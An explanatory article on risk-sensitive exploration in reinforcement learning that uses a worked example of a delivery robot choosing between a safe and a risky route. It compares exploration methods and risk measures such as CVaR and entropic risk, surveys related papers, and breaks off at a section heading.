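# Risk-sensitive exploration in reinforcement learning and the safety of training

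## What an agent risks by exploring

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Nobody gives the agent the right answers, so it has to try actions whose results are uncertain. Researchers call this exploration, and it causes much of the danger of training. An exploring robot can fall, and an exploring trading program can lose real money. Researchers working on risk-sensitive exploration study how an agent can learn what it needs while taking account of rare bad outcomes as well as average ones.

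At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot, and takes an action. The environment then gives it a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward in an episode. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which favours early rewards and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

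### A safe route and a risky route

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, and each trip is one episode. The safe route always gives a reward of 1. The risky route gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot crashes and receives −20. The robot starts with no information about these rewards or probabilities.

The mean return of the risky route is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.85. An agent that maximises the mean should therefore end up on the risky route and keep crashing on about one trip in twenty. If that is unacceptable, the objective is wrong, and improving the learning will not fix it.

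The robot risks crashing while it learns about the risky route. The chance of at least one crash in n trips is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.51 for 14 trips. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one crash, the robot must make 59 risky trips.

### How agents explore

The simplest rule is the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest estimated mean. Suppose the robot tries each route once and then acts greedily on plain averages. One crash in n risky trips gives an average of 3 − 23/n, which stays below 1 until n reaches 12. A crash on any of the first 11 risky trips, which has probability 0.43, therefore sends the robot to the safe route permanently, because it never makes the further trips that would correct the estimate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with three actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9,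 0.8 and 0.7. Two early successes with the worst action can keep a greedy agent on it indefinitely.

The usual fix is to have the agent sometimes act at random. An ε-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the lower estimate gets probability 0.05, however large the gap between the estimates. A table in Murphy gives 0.05 both when the estimates are 1 and 9 and when they are 4.9 and 5.1. A robot that has settled on the safe route therefore still takes the risky one on one trip in 20, and it crashes about once in 400 trips for as long as ε stays at 0.1.

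Optimism is more selective. The agent adds a bonus to each estimate, large for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest total. In the simplest version this upper confidence bound is

average reward of the action + c / √(number of times tried),

where c sets the strength of the optimism. Take c = 23, the distance between the best and worst payoffs on the risky route, and suppose that the robot's only risky trip ended in a crash. The bound for that route is −20 + 23 = 3. The bound for the safe route is 1 + 23/√n after n safe trips, and it drops below 3 at the 133rd. The robot then goes back to the risky route. Nothing has changed in the meantime except that the robot has become surer of the alternative.

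Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, was proposed in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what the environment might be like, draws one possibility from it, acts as if that possibility were true, and updates the distribution with the result. Suppose the robot knows the payoffs but not the crash probability p. The risky route has the higher mean payoff when 3 − 23p exceeds 1, which means p is below 0.087. If the robot starts with every value of p equally likely, it takes the risky route on its first trip with probability 0.087. After ten risky trips without a crash, that probability rises to 0.63. If the first risky trip ends in a crash instead, it falls to 0.0076, or about one trip in 130.

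Posterior sampling allocates trials better than ε-greedy does. Russo and colleagues give an example with one action that has a well-established success rate of 0.6, another with a well-established rate of 0.4, and a third that the agent has tried only a few times. Posterior sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively. ε-greedy divides its exploratory trials evenly among the actions, so half of those not spent on the leading action are wasted on the one already known to be worse.

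None of this makes the methods safe. The sampling robot was slow to try the risky route only because a uniform prior gives most of its weight to high crash probabilities. With a prior that favoured low ones, it would have taken that route at once. In tasks with many steps, posterior sampling draws a whole model of the environment at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that model to the end. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that such sustained exploration could do more harm than random actions, since a bad plan carried out consistently may be worse than scattered mistakes.

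Theorists mostly compare exploration methods by regret, the total shortfall during learning relative to the best policy under the chosen objective. When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T total steps. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

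But regret counts harm only as far as the objective does. If the objective is the mean, each safe trip adds 0.85 to the regret. Over 1,000 trips, a robot that makes only safe trips has a regret of 850 and no crashes, while one that makes only risky trips has a regret of zero and about 50 crashes. In this case, an algorithm with a good regret bound quickly learns to make the risky trips.

### Chance and ignorance

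The outcome of the robot's next risky trip is uncertain for two reasons. The environment is partly random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the agent learns. The agent also has incomplete knowledge of the environment, and more data reduces this epistemic uncertainty. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the first inherent uncertainty and the second parameter uncertainty.

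The returns of single risky trips have a standard deviation of 5.0, so the standard error of their average is 0.5 after 100 trips and 0.05 after 10,000. The robot's uncertainty about the mean almost disappears. The chance of a crash on the next trip stays at 0.05 however much data the robot collects, and the robot can avoid it only by taking the other route.

Confusing chance with ignorance leads to mistakes in both directions. Nearly half of all robots that make 14 risky trips never crash. Every one of their trips returns 3, so a method that measured risk by the spread of observed returns would find no risk. The posterior from the previous example does better, because after 14 trips without a crash it still gives a probability of about 0.26 that crashes are frequent enough to make the risky route the worse one. The opposite mistake is to treat chance as ignorance. Some methods reward an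 agent for reaching states that it predicts badly, on the theory that it can learn something there. Murphy describes the resulting "noisy TV problem", in which the agent keeps returning to something random because its predictions never improve.

Posterior sampling, by construction, separates the agent's uncertainty about the success probability from the noise in the outcomes. As Russo and colleagues stress, the agent draws a plausible success probability, not a plausible outcome. The draws vary widely when the agent has little data and vary less as it gets more, even if the outcomes stay just as noisy.

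### A safe policy and a safe training run

Safety can refer to the policy at the end of training or to the training that produced it, and one can be safe without the other. A robot may crash 30 times during training and then settle on the safe route. Another may train on the safe route without damage but take the risky one when deployed because its objective was badly chosen.

Researchers have not always kept these questions separate. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that are safe in only one of the two. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, define safe exploration more strictly, requiring the agent to respect the constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period. Wagener, Boots and Cheng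 (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observed that much recent work aimed at a safe policy after training, and that safety during training was still an open problem.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a method that learns a model of the environment with several that do not, using a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The model-based method exceeded the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes. The others exceeded it far more often, and the safety of their final policies did not indicate how safe they had been during training.

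The safety of a final policy and the safety of its training also need separate measurements. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, gives each task a cost, a signal that counts harm separately from the reward. A final policy counts as safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode. This is checked over 128 evaluation episodes after training, so a method can pass however often it broke the limit while learning. The benchmark also reports violations during training, which a reader needs to judge whether the training itself was safe.

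Whether exploration needs to be safe depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash wastes only some computing time, so only the final policy needs to be safe, provided that the simulator is accurate. When an agent trains on a physical robot or with real customers, both its exploration and its final policy need to be safe.

There is less agreement on how to score the training itself. One proposal is the average cost over all of training, which falls as unsafe steps become rarer. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) objects that an average reveals little about severity, and adds a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. Ten unsafe steps in a row and ten isolated ones have the same average, but a motor that overheats for ten seconds without a break may be damaged beyond repair.

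### Where the ideas came from

Risk-sensitive objectives are older than reinforcement learning as a field. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised a certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. Most work in that line assumes known transition probabilities, which a learning agent lacks. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" and adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, to the worst case. In Heger's illustration, two policies have expected returns of about 311 and 310, but the worst return of the first is about 44 and that of the second is still 310. Giving up one point of expected return to avoid that outcome seems worthwhile. But in the example of the two routes,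 the worst-case rule rejects the risky one for any crash probability above zero, even one in a billion, and García and Fernández report a later test in which such pessimism did more harm than good. They also describe a milder scheme, published by Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002, in which the agent gives more weight to outcomes that fall short of its estimates than to those that exceed them, and one parameter sets how much more. Anyone who borrows such a parameter should check its sign, because the survey makes positive values of the risk parameter cautious in one definition and negative values cautious in the formula that follows.

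García and Fernández divided the field into two families of methods. The first changes the objective, and therefore which policy is best. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk that guides the choice of actions. The families overlap, because an agent with a new objective also explores differently. A year later, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a short list of practical problems in AI safety. They noted that common exploration methods, which choose actions randomly or optimistically, do nothing to avoid danger, and that engineers often rely on hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For other cases, they suggested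 risk-sensitive objectives, demonstrations, simulation, exploration within bounds known to be safe, and oversight by a trusted policy or a person.

### What to decide before training starts

Whoever runs the training has to settle several things in advance, and the earlier answers limit the later ones.

1. Which risk measure, the rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number, will define the best policy? The mean picks the risky route and the worst case picks the safe one, with a good deal of room between them.
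2. How will the agent see enough rare bad outcomes to learn the cautious policy? On the risky route even one crash can take dozens of trips to appear.
3. Should the agent treat its own ignorance as a reason to try something, as optimism does, or as a reason to hold back?
4. What data exist already, and how many new episodes will go into each batch before the policy changes?
5. How much harm may training do? This calls for a cost signal and a budget for each episode.
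6. Is there a region that current data certify as safe, or a backup policy to which the agent can switch when it gets into trouble?
7. What guarantee does the application need, and who will vouch for the assumptions behind it? Without outside knowledge an agent may have to reach a bad state before it can recognise it as bad.
8. If the learner is a language model, which of its attempts can affect anything outside the training system?
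9. How many complete runs, differing only in their random seed, will it take to believe the result? The greedy robot can end on either route, depending on whether it happens to crash in its first 11 risky trips.

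## Choosing a measure of risk

Several risk measures lie between the mean, which is better for the risky route, and the worst case, which is better for the safe one. These measures depend on different parts of the distribution of returns, so they can rank the two routes differently.

### The candidates on two routes

Let R be the return of one episode. The safe route always returns 1, so it scores 1 under each of the first four measures below, and the robot takes the risky route only if that route scores more than 1.

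The simplest correction to the mean subtracts a penalty for spread, giving E[R] − c × Var[R]. The variance of the risky route is 23² × 0.95 × 0.05 = 25.1. With c = 0.05 the route scores 1.85 − 1.26 = 0.59, so the robot takes the safe route, which scores 1. It prefers the safe route whenever c is above about 0.034. But variance penalises good luck as well as bad. A third route that paid 1 on 95 per cent of trips and 21 on the rest would never do worse than the safe route. Its mean would be 2 and its variance 19, so with c = 0.1 it would score only 0.1, and the robot would still choose the safe route.

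Entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which is cautious for β below 0 and risk-seeking for β above 0. For the risky route at β = −0.1,

E[exp(−0.1R)] = 0.95 × e^(−0.3) + 0.05 × e² = 0.704 + 0.369 = 1.073,

and log(1.073) / (−0.1) = −0.71. At β = +0.1 the same calculation gives log(1.289) / 0.1 = 2.54, which is more than the mean. The robot changes routes at about β = −0.048.

For small β, entropic risk is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, as *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) and other papers point out. When the bad outcome is far from the rest, this approximation can be inaccurate even for a β that seems small. At β = −0.05, it gives the risky route a value of 1.22, which favors taking it, while the exact value is 0.95.

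A negative β can also be interpreted as planning against an adversary who changes the probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses a known duality in which the entropic value is the lowest total the adversary can produce, where the total is the mean plus a penalty for moving away from the true probabilities. At β = −0.1 the adversary raises the crash probability from 0.05 to 0.34. The mean falls to −4.92, the penalty adds back 4.21, and the total is again −0.71. A cautious entropic objective therefore also gives some protection against an underestimated crash probability.

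Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of risky trips consists of the 5 per cent that crash and another 5 per cent that return 3:

(0.05 × (−20) + 0.05 × 3) / 0.1 = −8.5.

When α is at least 0.05, the risky route's CVaR is 3 − 1.15/α, so that route is preferred only when α exceeds 0.575. When α is 0.05 or less, its CVaR is −20, and it would still be −20 if successful trips returned 300 instead of 3, because CVaR depends only on returns in the tail.

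Most algorithms use an equivalent formula, the maximum over y of y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α, where (y − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it does not. The best y is the α-quantile of the returns, also known as the value at risk. Here y is 3, so the formula gives 3 − 0.05 × 23 / 0.1 = −8.5. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below that quantile. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) includes this definition in its list of measures. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) correctly restricts it to continuous returns. In our example, every risky trip returns 3 or less, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives the plain mean, 1.85, instead of −8.5.

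The worst case is the lowest possible return, −20, whatever its probability. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use a milder measure, the expected lowest return among N independent draws. With N = 2, the risky route scores 0.9025 × 3 − 0.0975 × 20 = 0.76, slightly below the alternative.

The last candidate keeps the mean return as the objective and limits harm with a separate constraint. The agent maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C is the cost of an episode and d is the budget. If each crash costs 1, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.05. With a budget of 0.02, the best policy picks the risky route at random on 40 per cent of trips and has a mean return of 1.34. The expected cost does not show how the harm is spread over episodes, and a cost that counts crashes gives a scratch and a write-off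 the same weight. A later section covers how to keep an agent within its budget.

| Measure | Score of the risky route | Robot's choice | Crash probability at which it would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.85 | risky | 0.087 |
| Mean − 0.05 × variance | 0.59 | safe | 0.041 |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | −0.71 | safe | 0.025 |
| Entropic, β = +0.1 | 2.54 | risky | 0.20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −8.5 | safe | 0.0087 |
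| Worst case | −20 | safe | 0 |
| Mean, with at most 0.02 crashes per trip | 1.85, cost 0.05 | risky on 40% of trips | 0.02 for risky on every trip |

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, which Ruszczyński and Zhang state for costs. In terms of returns, a plan that never does worse than another must not score lower, adding a sure bonus must raise the score by exactly that amount, doubling every return must double the score, and a blend of two plans must not score below the same blend of their scores. CVaR and the worst case meet all four. Mean minus variance fails the first, as the lottery route shows. Entropic risk fails the doubling condition, since at β = −0.03 the robot takes the risky route, but it takes the safe one at the same β if every reward is doubled.

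### Once per episode or at every step

When an episode has more than one step, a risk measure can be static or nested. A static measure applies once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested measure, also called dynamic or recursive, applies at every step, to the reward at that step plus the risk-adjusted value of the steps that follow.

Suppose that an episode consists of two trips and that the first has to use the risky route, so the robot chooses only the second. To maximise static CVaR at level 0.1, it should take the safe route if the first trip goes well and the risky route again if the first trip ends in a crash. A crash on the first trip already puts the episode among the worst tenth. All of those episodes count towards the average, so within them only the mean matters, and the risky route has the higher mean. Taking the risky route after a crash looks reckless if the second trip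 is judged alone, since a single risky trip has a CVaR of −8.5 and a safe one has a CVaR of 1. Over the whole episode, however, this plan has a CVaR of −7.08, compared with −7.5 for taking the safe route however the first trip goes.

This is time inconsistency: the best plan at the start is not the one that the same measure would recommend later. Xu and colleagues describe it as typical of static measures other than entropic risk. (Usage varies. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) calls a policy time-consistent and a system of preferences dynamically consistent, and the first does not always follow from the second.)

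The robot is in the same place after a good first trip as after a crash, so a policy based only on its position cannot follow the plan. The standard solution, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, adds the return so far to the state. The robot then minimises its expected shortfall below a fixed threshold, the y in the CVaR formula, which is 4 here. After a good trip, it needs 1 more and takes the safe route, which leaves no shortfall, while the risky one leaves 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 on average. After a crash, it needs 24 more and takes the risky route, where the expected shortfall is 22.15, compared with 23 on the safe one. For a fixed y, this is an ordinary problem of optimising an average, so the only remaining step is to search for the best y. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains the extra variable as the information required to keep later decisions consistent with the initial objective.

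Another approach adds the current risk level to the state instead of the return so far. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that popular versions of this approach for CVaR can miss the best policy no matter how finely the risk levels are divided, although a similar method works for value at risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls the usual practice of training one universal policy on such a state "structurally flawed". Anyone who takes over older CVaR code should check which of the two variables it adds to the state.

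Nested measures avoid the inconsistency. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure must have the nested form. However, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that caution compounds in nested measures. A level of 0.1 applied at each step is therefore much more cautious than the same level applied to the whole episode. For an episode of ten risky trips, the mean return is 18.5 and the static CVaR at level 0.1 is −15.7, but the nested CVaR at the same level is ten times −8.5, or −85. That is the return of an episode with five crashes, and the chance of five or more is about 6 in 100,000.

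Entropic risk doesn't require a choice between static and nested forms, because the two are the same. The return so far multiplies the exponential term for every remaining option by the same factor, so it cannot change how the options rank, and a crash doesn't make a robot more or less cautious.

### How agents optimise each measure

Standard algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its reward plus the expected value of the next state. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a counterpart for entropic risk:

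exp(β Q(s, a)) = E[exp(β (r + V(s′)))],

where Q is the value of action a in state s, r the reward and V the value of the next state s′. Rewards now multiply along an episode where they used to add. An agent can estimate the right-hand side without bias by averaging over samples, which is not true of its logarithm. For β below 0 the best action has the smallest exponential. At β = −0.1 the robot compares 0.905 for the safe route with 1.073 for the risky one.

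A second approach learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. CVaR is then the average of the distribution's lowest quantiles, as *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. An easy mistake is to pick, at every step, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites Lim and Malik (2022) as showing that existing methods of this kind optimise neither the static nor the nested objective.

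The third approach uses policy gradients. The agent runs a batch of N episodes, keeps the αN with the lowest returns, and makes the actions in each one less likely in proportion to how far its return fell below the α-quantile. At α = 0.05, it discards 95 per cent of its data. The gradient can also be zero, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. In a batch of 20 risky trips with α = 0.1, this happens with probability 0.36, because none of the trips crashes and every return equals the quantile.

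A related defect is called "blindness to success". In a maze experiment in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), up to half of the training episodes eventually followed a long, safe path, but the update excluded these successes because they lay outside the tail. The paper's remedy was to start with mild risk aversion and move gradually to the target level. Mead and colleagues object that an agent trained this way may get stuck at the risk-neutral policy when the cautious one is very different.

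Mead and colleagues' own method keeps every episode but caps its return. They prove that maximising the mean of the capped returns also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the α-quantile of the best policy's returns. For the robot at α = 0.1, that quantile is 1. With the cap at 1, the risky route averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 and correctly loses to the safe route, but with any cap above 2.1 it wins. The right cap isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it from the current policy. If the robot already took the risky route on more than 95 per cent of trips, the estimated cap would be 3 and the robot would keep taking that route. Starting from a low cap, as they do, makes this less likely.

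Two papers from 2026 try to reduce this waste. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles, which have their own Bellman equation and so can be learned from all the data. Adding the quantile gradient to the CVaR gradient made learning substantially more efficient in their tests. Muni and colleagues start from the shortfall formulation, which originally gave the agent no reward until the episode ended. They instead give it a reward at each step equal to the reduction in its shortfall, with no reward for going beyond the threshold.

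The method was tested on a grid where each move carries a penalty of 1 and entering a crater carries a penalty of 10, with ten seeds and 10,000 test episodes for each policy. As α fell, the agent entered fewer craters, and somewhere between α = 0.6 and 0.5 it switched to a longer, safer path. One training run covers all risk levels. The experiments used only tables of values, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

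### Training that breaks down

Some measures of risk, such as variance, are sound in theory but hard to train on. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, attributed this difficulty to the squared return in the gradient, which makes updates very sensitive to the size of the rewards. Shrinking the rewards does not help, because the mean shrinks in proportion and the variance with the square, so the best policy may change. In their maze, raising the reward at the goal from 20 to 40 made the variance-based methods perform worse, even though the cautious path had no randomness and its variance stayed at zero.

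Other methods penalise the variance of individual rewards instead of the variance of the return. This is a poor substitute, since a perfectly predictable episode can contain very unequal rewards. One such method replaces each reward r with r − λr² plus a term that depends on the average reward. With λ = 0.1, the first two terms turn a goal reward of 20 into −20, and the agent learns to avoid the goal.

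Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation, half the expected absolute difference between two independent returns. For the risky route, it is 1.09. Doubling the rewards doubles the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, they added noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward for landing on the right. The variance-based methods failed to learn to land reliably. The agent trained with the Gini deviation got returns comparable to a risk-neutral agent's and landed on the left more often. The method is slow because each update needs a batch of complete episodes.

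Exponentials can also produce numbers too large or too small for a computer to represent. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, each step gives a reward of 1. At β = 1, an episode of 150 steps has an exponentiated return of e^150, or about 10^65, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 10^38. At β = −1, the return is about 10^−65, which the computer rounds to zero. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict such exponentials at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and gradients all but vanished for negative β and exploded for positive β, and only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. Exponentials can fail even without a neural network. On a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff, a plain table of values at β = −10 produced a policy that never reached its destination.

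The first of two recent remedies avoids the exponentials by using the adversary from the duality. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, have the agent learn a model of the environment and then a second, distorted model, which makes bad outcomes likelier but pays a penalty for departing from the first. An ordinary algorithm then trains the policy in the distorted model. (Their risk parameter is the reciprocal of β as used here, so their −2 is −0.5.)

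In one of their tasks, an agent crosses a square and earns more the closer to a side wall it exits, but loses 100 if it goes through the wall. At −2 the agent mostly left through the middle, and at +2 it mostly left close to the walls. They also tested the method on three simulated robots (an inverted pendulum, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), with random noise added to the reward in part of the space. Over ten runs, the method learned to avoid the noisy part and reached higher returns than methods based on the Gini deviation, per-step variance and direct exponentials.

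The second remedy, from Granados and Pacheco in 2026, needs no model of the environment. The network outputs the logarithm of the exponential value. The gradient still contains a factor that can explode, so the algorithm isolates that factor, rescales it across each batch of data and clips it. With these changes, the agent learned optimal policies in all four CartPole settings. On the inverted pendulum, the agent sought out the noisy region at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1, with high returns in both cases over five seeds. An older exponential method did badly at both values. The new algorithm also beat the older method on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant over ten seeds. It roughly matched a per-step variance method on the first two and did better on Ant, the task with the most dimensions. Granados and Pacheco warn that their fixes may not be enough in every setting.

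These results are good evidence of numerical stability and weaker evidence of safety. In the robot tasks, the added noise has a mean of zero, so the agent gives up little by avoiding the noisy region. The noise also occurs at every step there, so the agent notices the danger almost at once. The delivery robot, by contrast, must give up 0.85 per trip to avoid a crash that it may not see for dozens of trips.

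### Setting the measure and its level

As the last column of the table suggests, a designer can set the level by asking the people who bear the risk what crash probability would make the two routes equally acceptable, then solving for the parameter. If they answer one in a thousand, the CVaR level is 0.0115 and the entropic β is about −0.29. Both are far more cautious than the values in the table, which shows that it is hard to judge how cautious a round number like α = 0.1 is without working through a concrete case.

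Static CVaR is the natural choice when someone has to state and defend the risk level, because a manager or a regulator can understand "the average of the worst tenth of episodes". Mead and colleagues chose it for that reason. However, the state must include the return so far, and a small α requires many episodes (see the next section). Entropic risk gives simpler policies, and a policy that is optimal at the start of an episode remains optimal partway through. It also gives some protection against errors in the model. But β has no intuitive meaning and must be reset whenever the reward scale changes. Positive values of β are also useful, notably in training language models (discussed in a later section).

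A nested measure suits tasks where each decision must be defensible when the agent makes it, as long as whoever sets the risk level allows for compounding across decisions. A separate cost is better when harm and reward have no common scale, as with injuries and delivery times, or when the law sets a limit. Optimizing for the worst case makes sense only if the possible outcomes are known and the worst is intolerable however unlikely it is. A variance penalty has little to recommend it unless returns are roughly symmetric and the reward scale is fixed.

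Whichever measure is chosen, the two routes are worth running through the training code before a long run. If CVaR at level 0.1 comes out as 1.85, the code uses the shortcut formula. If entropic risk at −0.1 comes out as 2.54, the code uses the opposite sign convention, and the agent will learn to seek the risk it was supposed to avoid.

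## Exploring enough to learn a cautious policy

Once the robot knows the odds, a risk measure determines which route it should prefer. But it still has to learn the odds, and caution makes that harder. A cautious agent avoids the uncertain actions it would have to try, and it can learn much about the worst outcomes only from bad episodes.

Suppose the crash probability on the risky route were 0.005 instead of 0.05. The route's CVaR at level 0.1 would then be 3 − 23 × 0.005 / 0.1 = 1.85, so even a cautious robot should take it. But one crash in n risky trips gives an estimated CVaR of 3 − 230/n (or −20 if n is below 10), which stays below the safe route's value of 1 until n reaches 115. A robot that acts greedily on this estimate therefore permanently abandons the better route if it crashes on any of its first 114 risky trips, which happens with probability 0.44. A robot that greedily maximises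 the mean abandons it only if it crashes on one of the first 11, which happens with probability 0.05.

The tail is also hard to measure. With the original crash probability of 0.05, the standard error of the estimated CVaR after 100 risky trips is 5.0, ten times that of the mean.

The methods below are designed to learn a cautious policy in as few episodes as possible, not to keep the robot from crashing during training.

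### Optimism under a risk measure

The usual remedy is to apply optimism to the risk measure instead of the mean. For each action, the agent estimates the best CVaR or entropic value that is plausible given its data, then chooses the action with the best estimate. The agent still accounts for the risk from random outcomes, but its optimism encourages it to try actions it has little data on.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) did this for entropic risk, in tasks with H steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it averages exp(β(r + V(s′))) over the N past visits. It then adds a bonus proportional to |e^(βH) − 1| / √N if β is positive, or subtracts it if β is negative, because good outcomes then have small exponentials. Finally, it takes the logarithm, divides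 by β and follows the action with the highest result.

At β = −0.1, the risky route has an exponential average of 1.073. Subtracting a bonus of 0.2 leaves 0.873, which corresponds to a value of 1.36, so the robot tries the route instead of a well-tested safe one worth 1. Adding the same bonus would give a value of −2.41. If a programmer adds the bonus for both signs of β, a cautious agent will avoid everything unfamiliar, and no crash will reveal the mistake.

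The bonus also grows with |β|. On the ordinary reward scale, it is proportional to (e^(|β|H) − 1)/|β|. For a 10-step episode, this factor is 17 at |β| = 0.1 and about 22,000 at |β| = 1, although the return can't exceed 10. The algorithm caps its estimates at the highest possible return, so at |β| = 1 the agent needs a very large number of visits before its data affect its behavior.

For CVaR, *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) alters the estimated distribution of returns rather than the rewards. The agent moves probability c/√n from the bottom of the distribution to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried the action, and then computes the CVaR. A standard inequality limits how far a distribution estimated from n samples can lie from the true one, so with a large enough c, the computed CVaR is at least as high as the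 true CVaR, with high probability and at every level α at once.

If c = 1 and the robot has crashed on 5 per cent of its risky trips, the shift reduces the crash probability it acts on to 0.05 − 1/√n, or to zero if that is negative. At α = 0.1 the robot switches routes at a crash probability of 0.0087, so it prefers the risky route until n is about 586, by which time it has crashed about 29 times. In the earlier example, where the crash probability is 0.005, the same optimism keeps the robot trying the risky route after an early crash that would otherwise have ended its trials.

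Keramati and colleagues tested the method at α = 0.25 on simulated versions of three tasks, which were replacing a machine, treating HIV and dosing insulin. The machine task has a chain of 25 states, and the choice that distinguishes a cautious policy comes in the last one, which an agent choosing at random would reach about once in 17 million episodes. Over ten runs the optimistic agent converged quickly to the best CVaR, and it learned much faster than ε-greedy agents on the HIV task too. The proof of optimism covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy and doesn't bound how long the search for the best one takes. The agent also maximises the CVaR of the remaining return at every step, which is the faulty shortcut described in the previous section. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the agent to policies without memory of past rewards can give worse results.

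In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved the first regret bound for CVaR over whole episodes. Their algorithm plans in an optimistic model of the environment, in which every poorly known action has some chance of leading to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, replaced the imaginary state with a bonus. For a single choice among A actions, repeated over K rounds, they score each action by the CVaR formula from the previous section, with the bonus subtracted from the average shortfall:

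score = maximum over y of y − (average shortfall below y − bonus)/α.

With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2αL/n) + L/n, where L = log(AK/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The α under the root keeps the bonus small. At the right y, returns fall below y in at most a fraction α of rounds, so the shortfall varies little. An earlier algorithm left out the L/n term, and its optimism is guaranteed only for continuous returns, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that earns either 3 or −20.

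Their version for longer episodes, CVaR-UCBVI, runs on a state that includes the remaining return target:

1. Using transition probabilities estimated from past episodes, the algorithm works backwards to find the lowest expected shortfall from every state and every remaining target. It subtracts a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
2. It chooses the starting target y that maximises y minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
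3. During the episode it takes the action with the lowest estimated shortfall and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.
4. It adds the observed transitions to its data and plans again.

The remaining target is the extra variable that the previous section's two-trip plan depended on, so the agent can learn the true CVaR-optimal plan.

### How much more data CVaR needs

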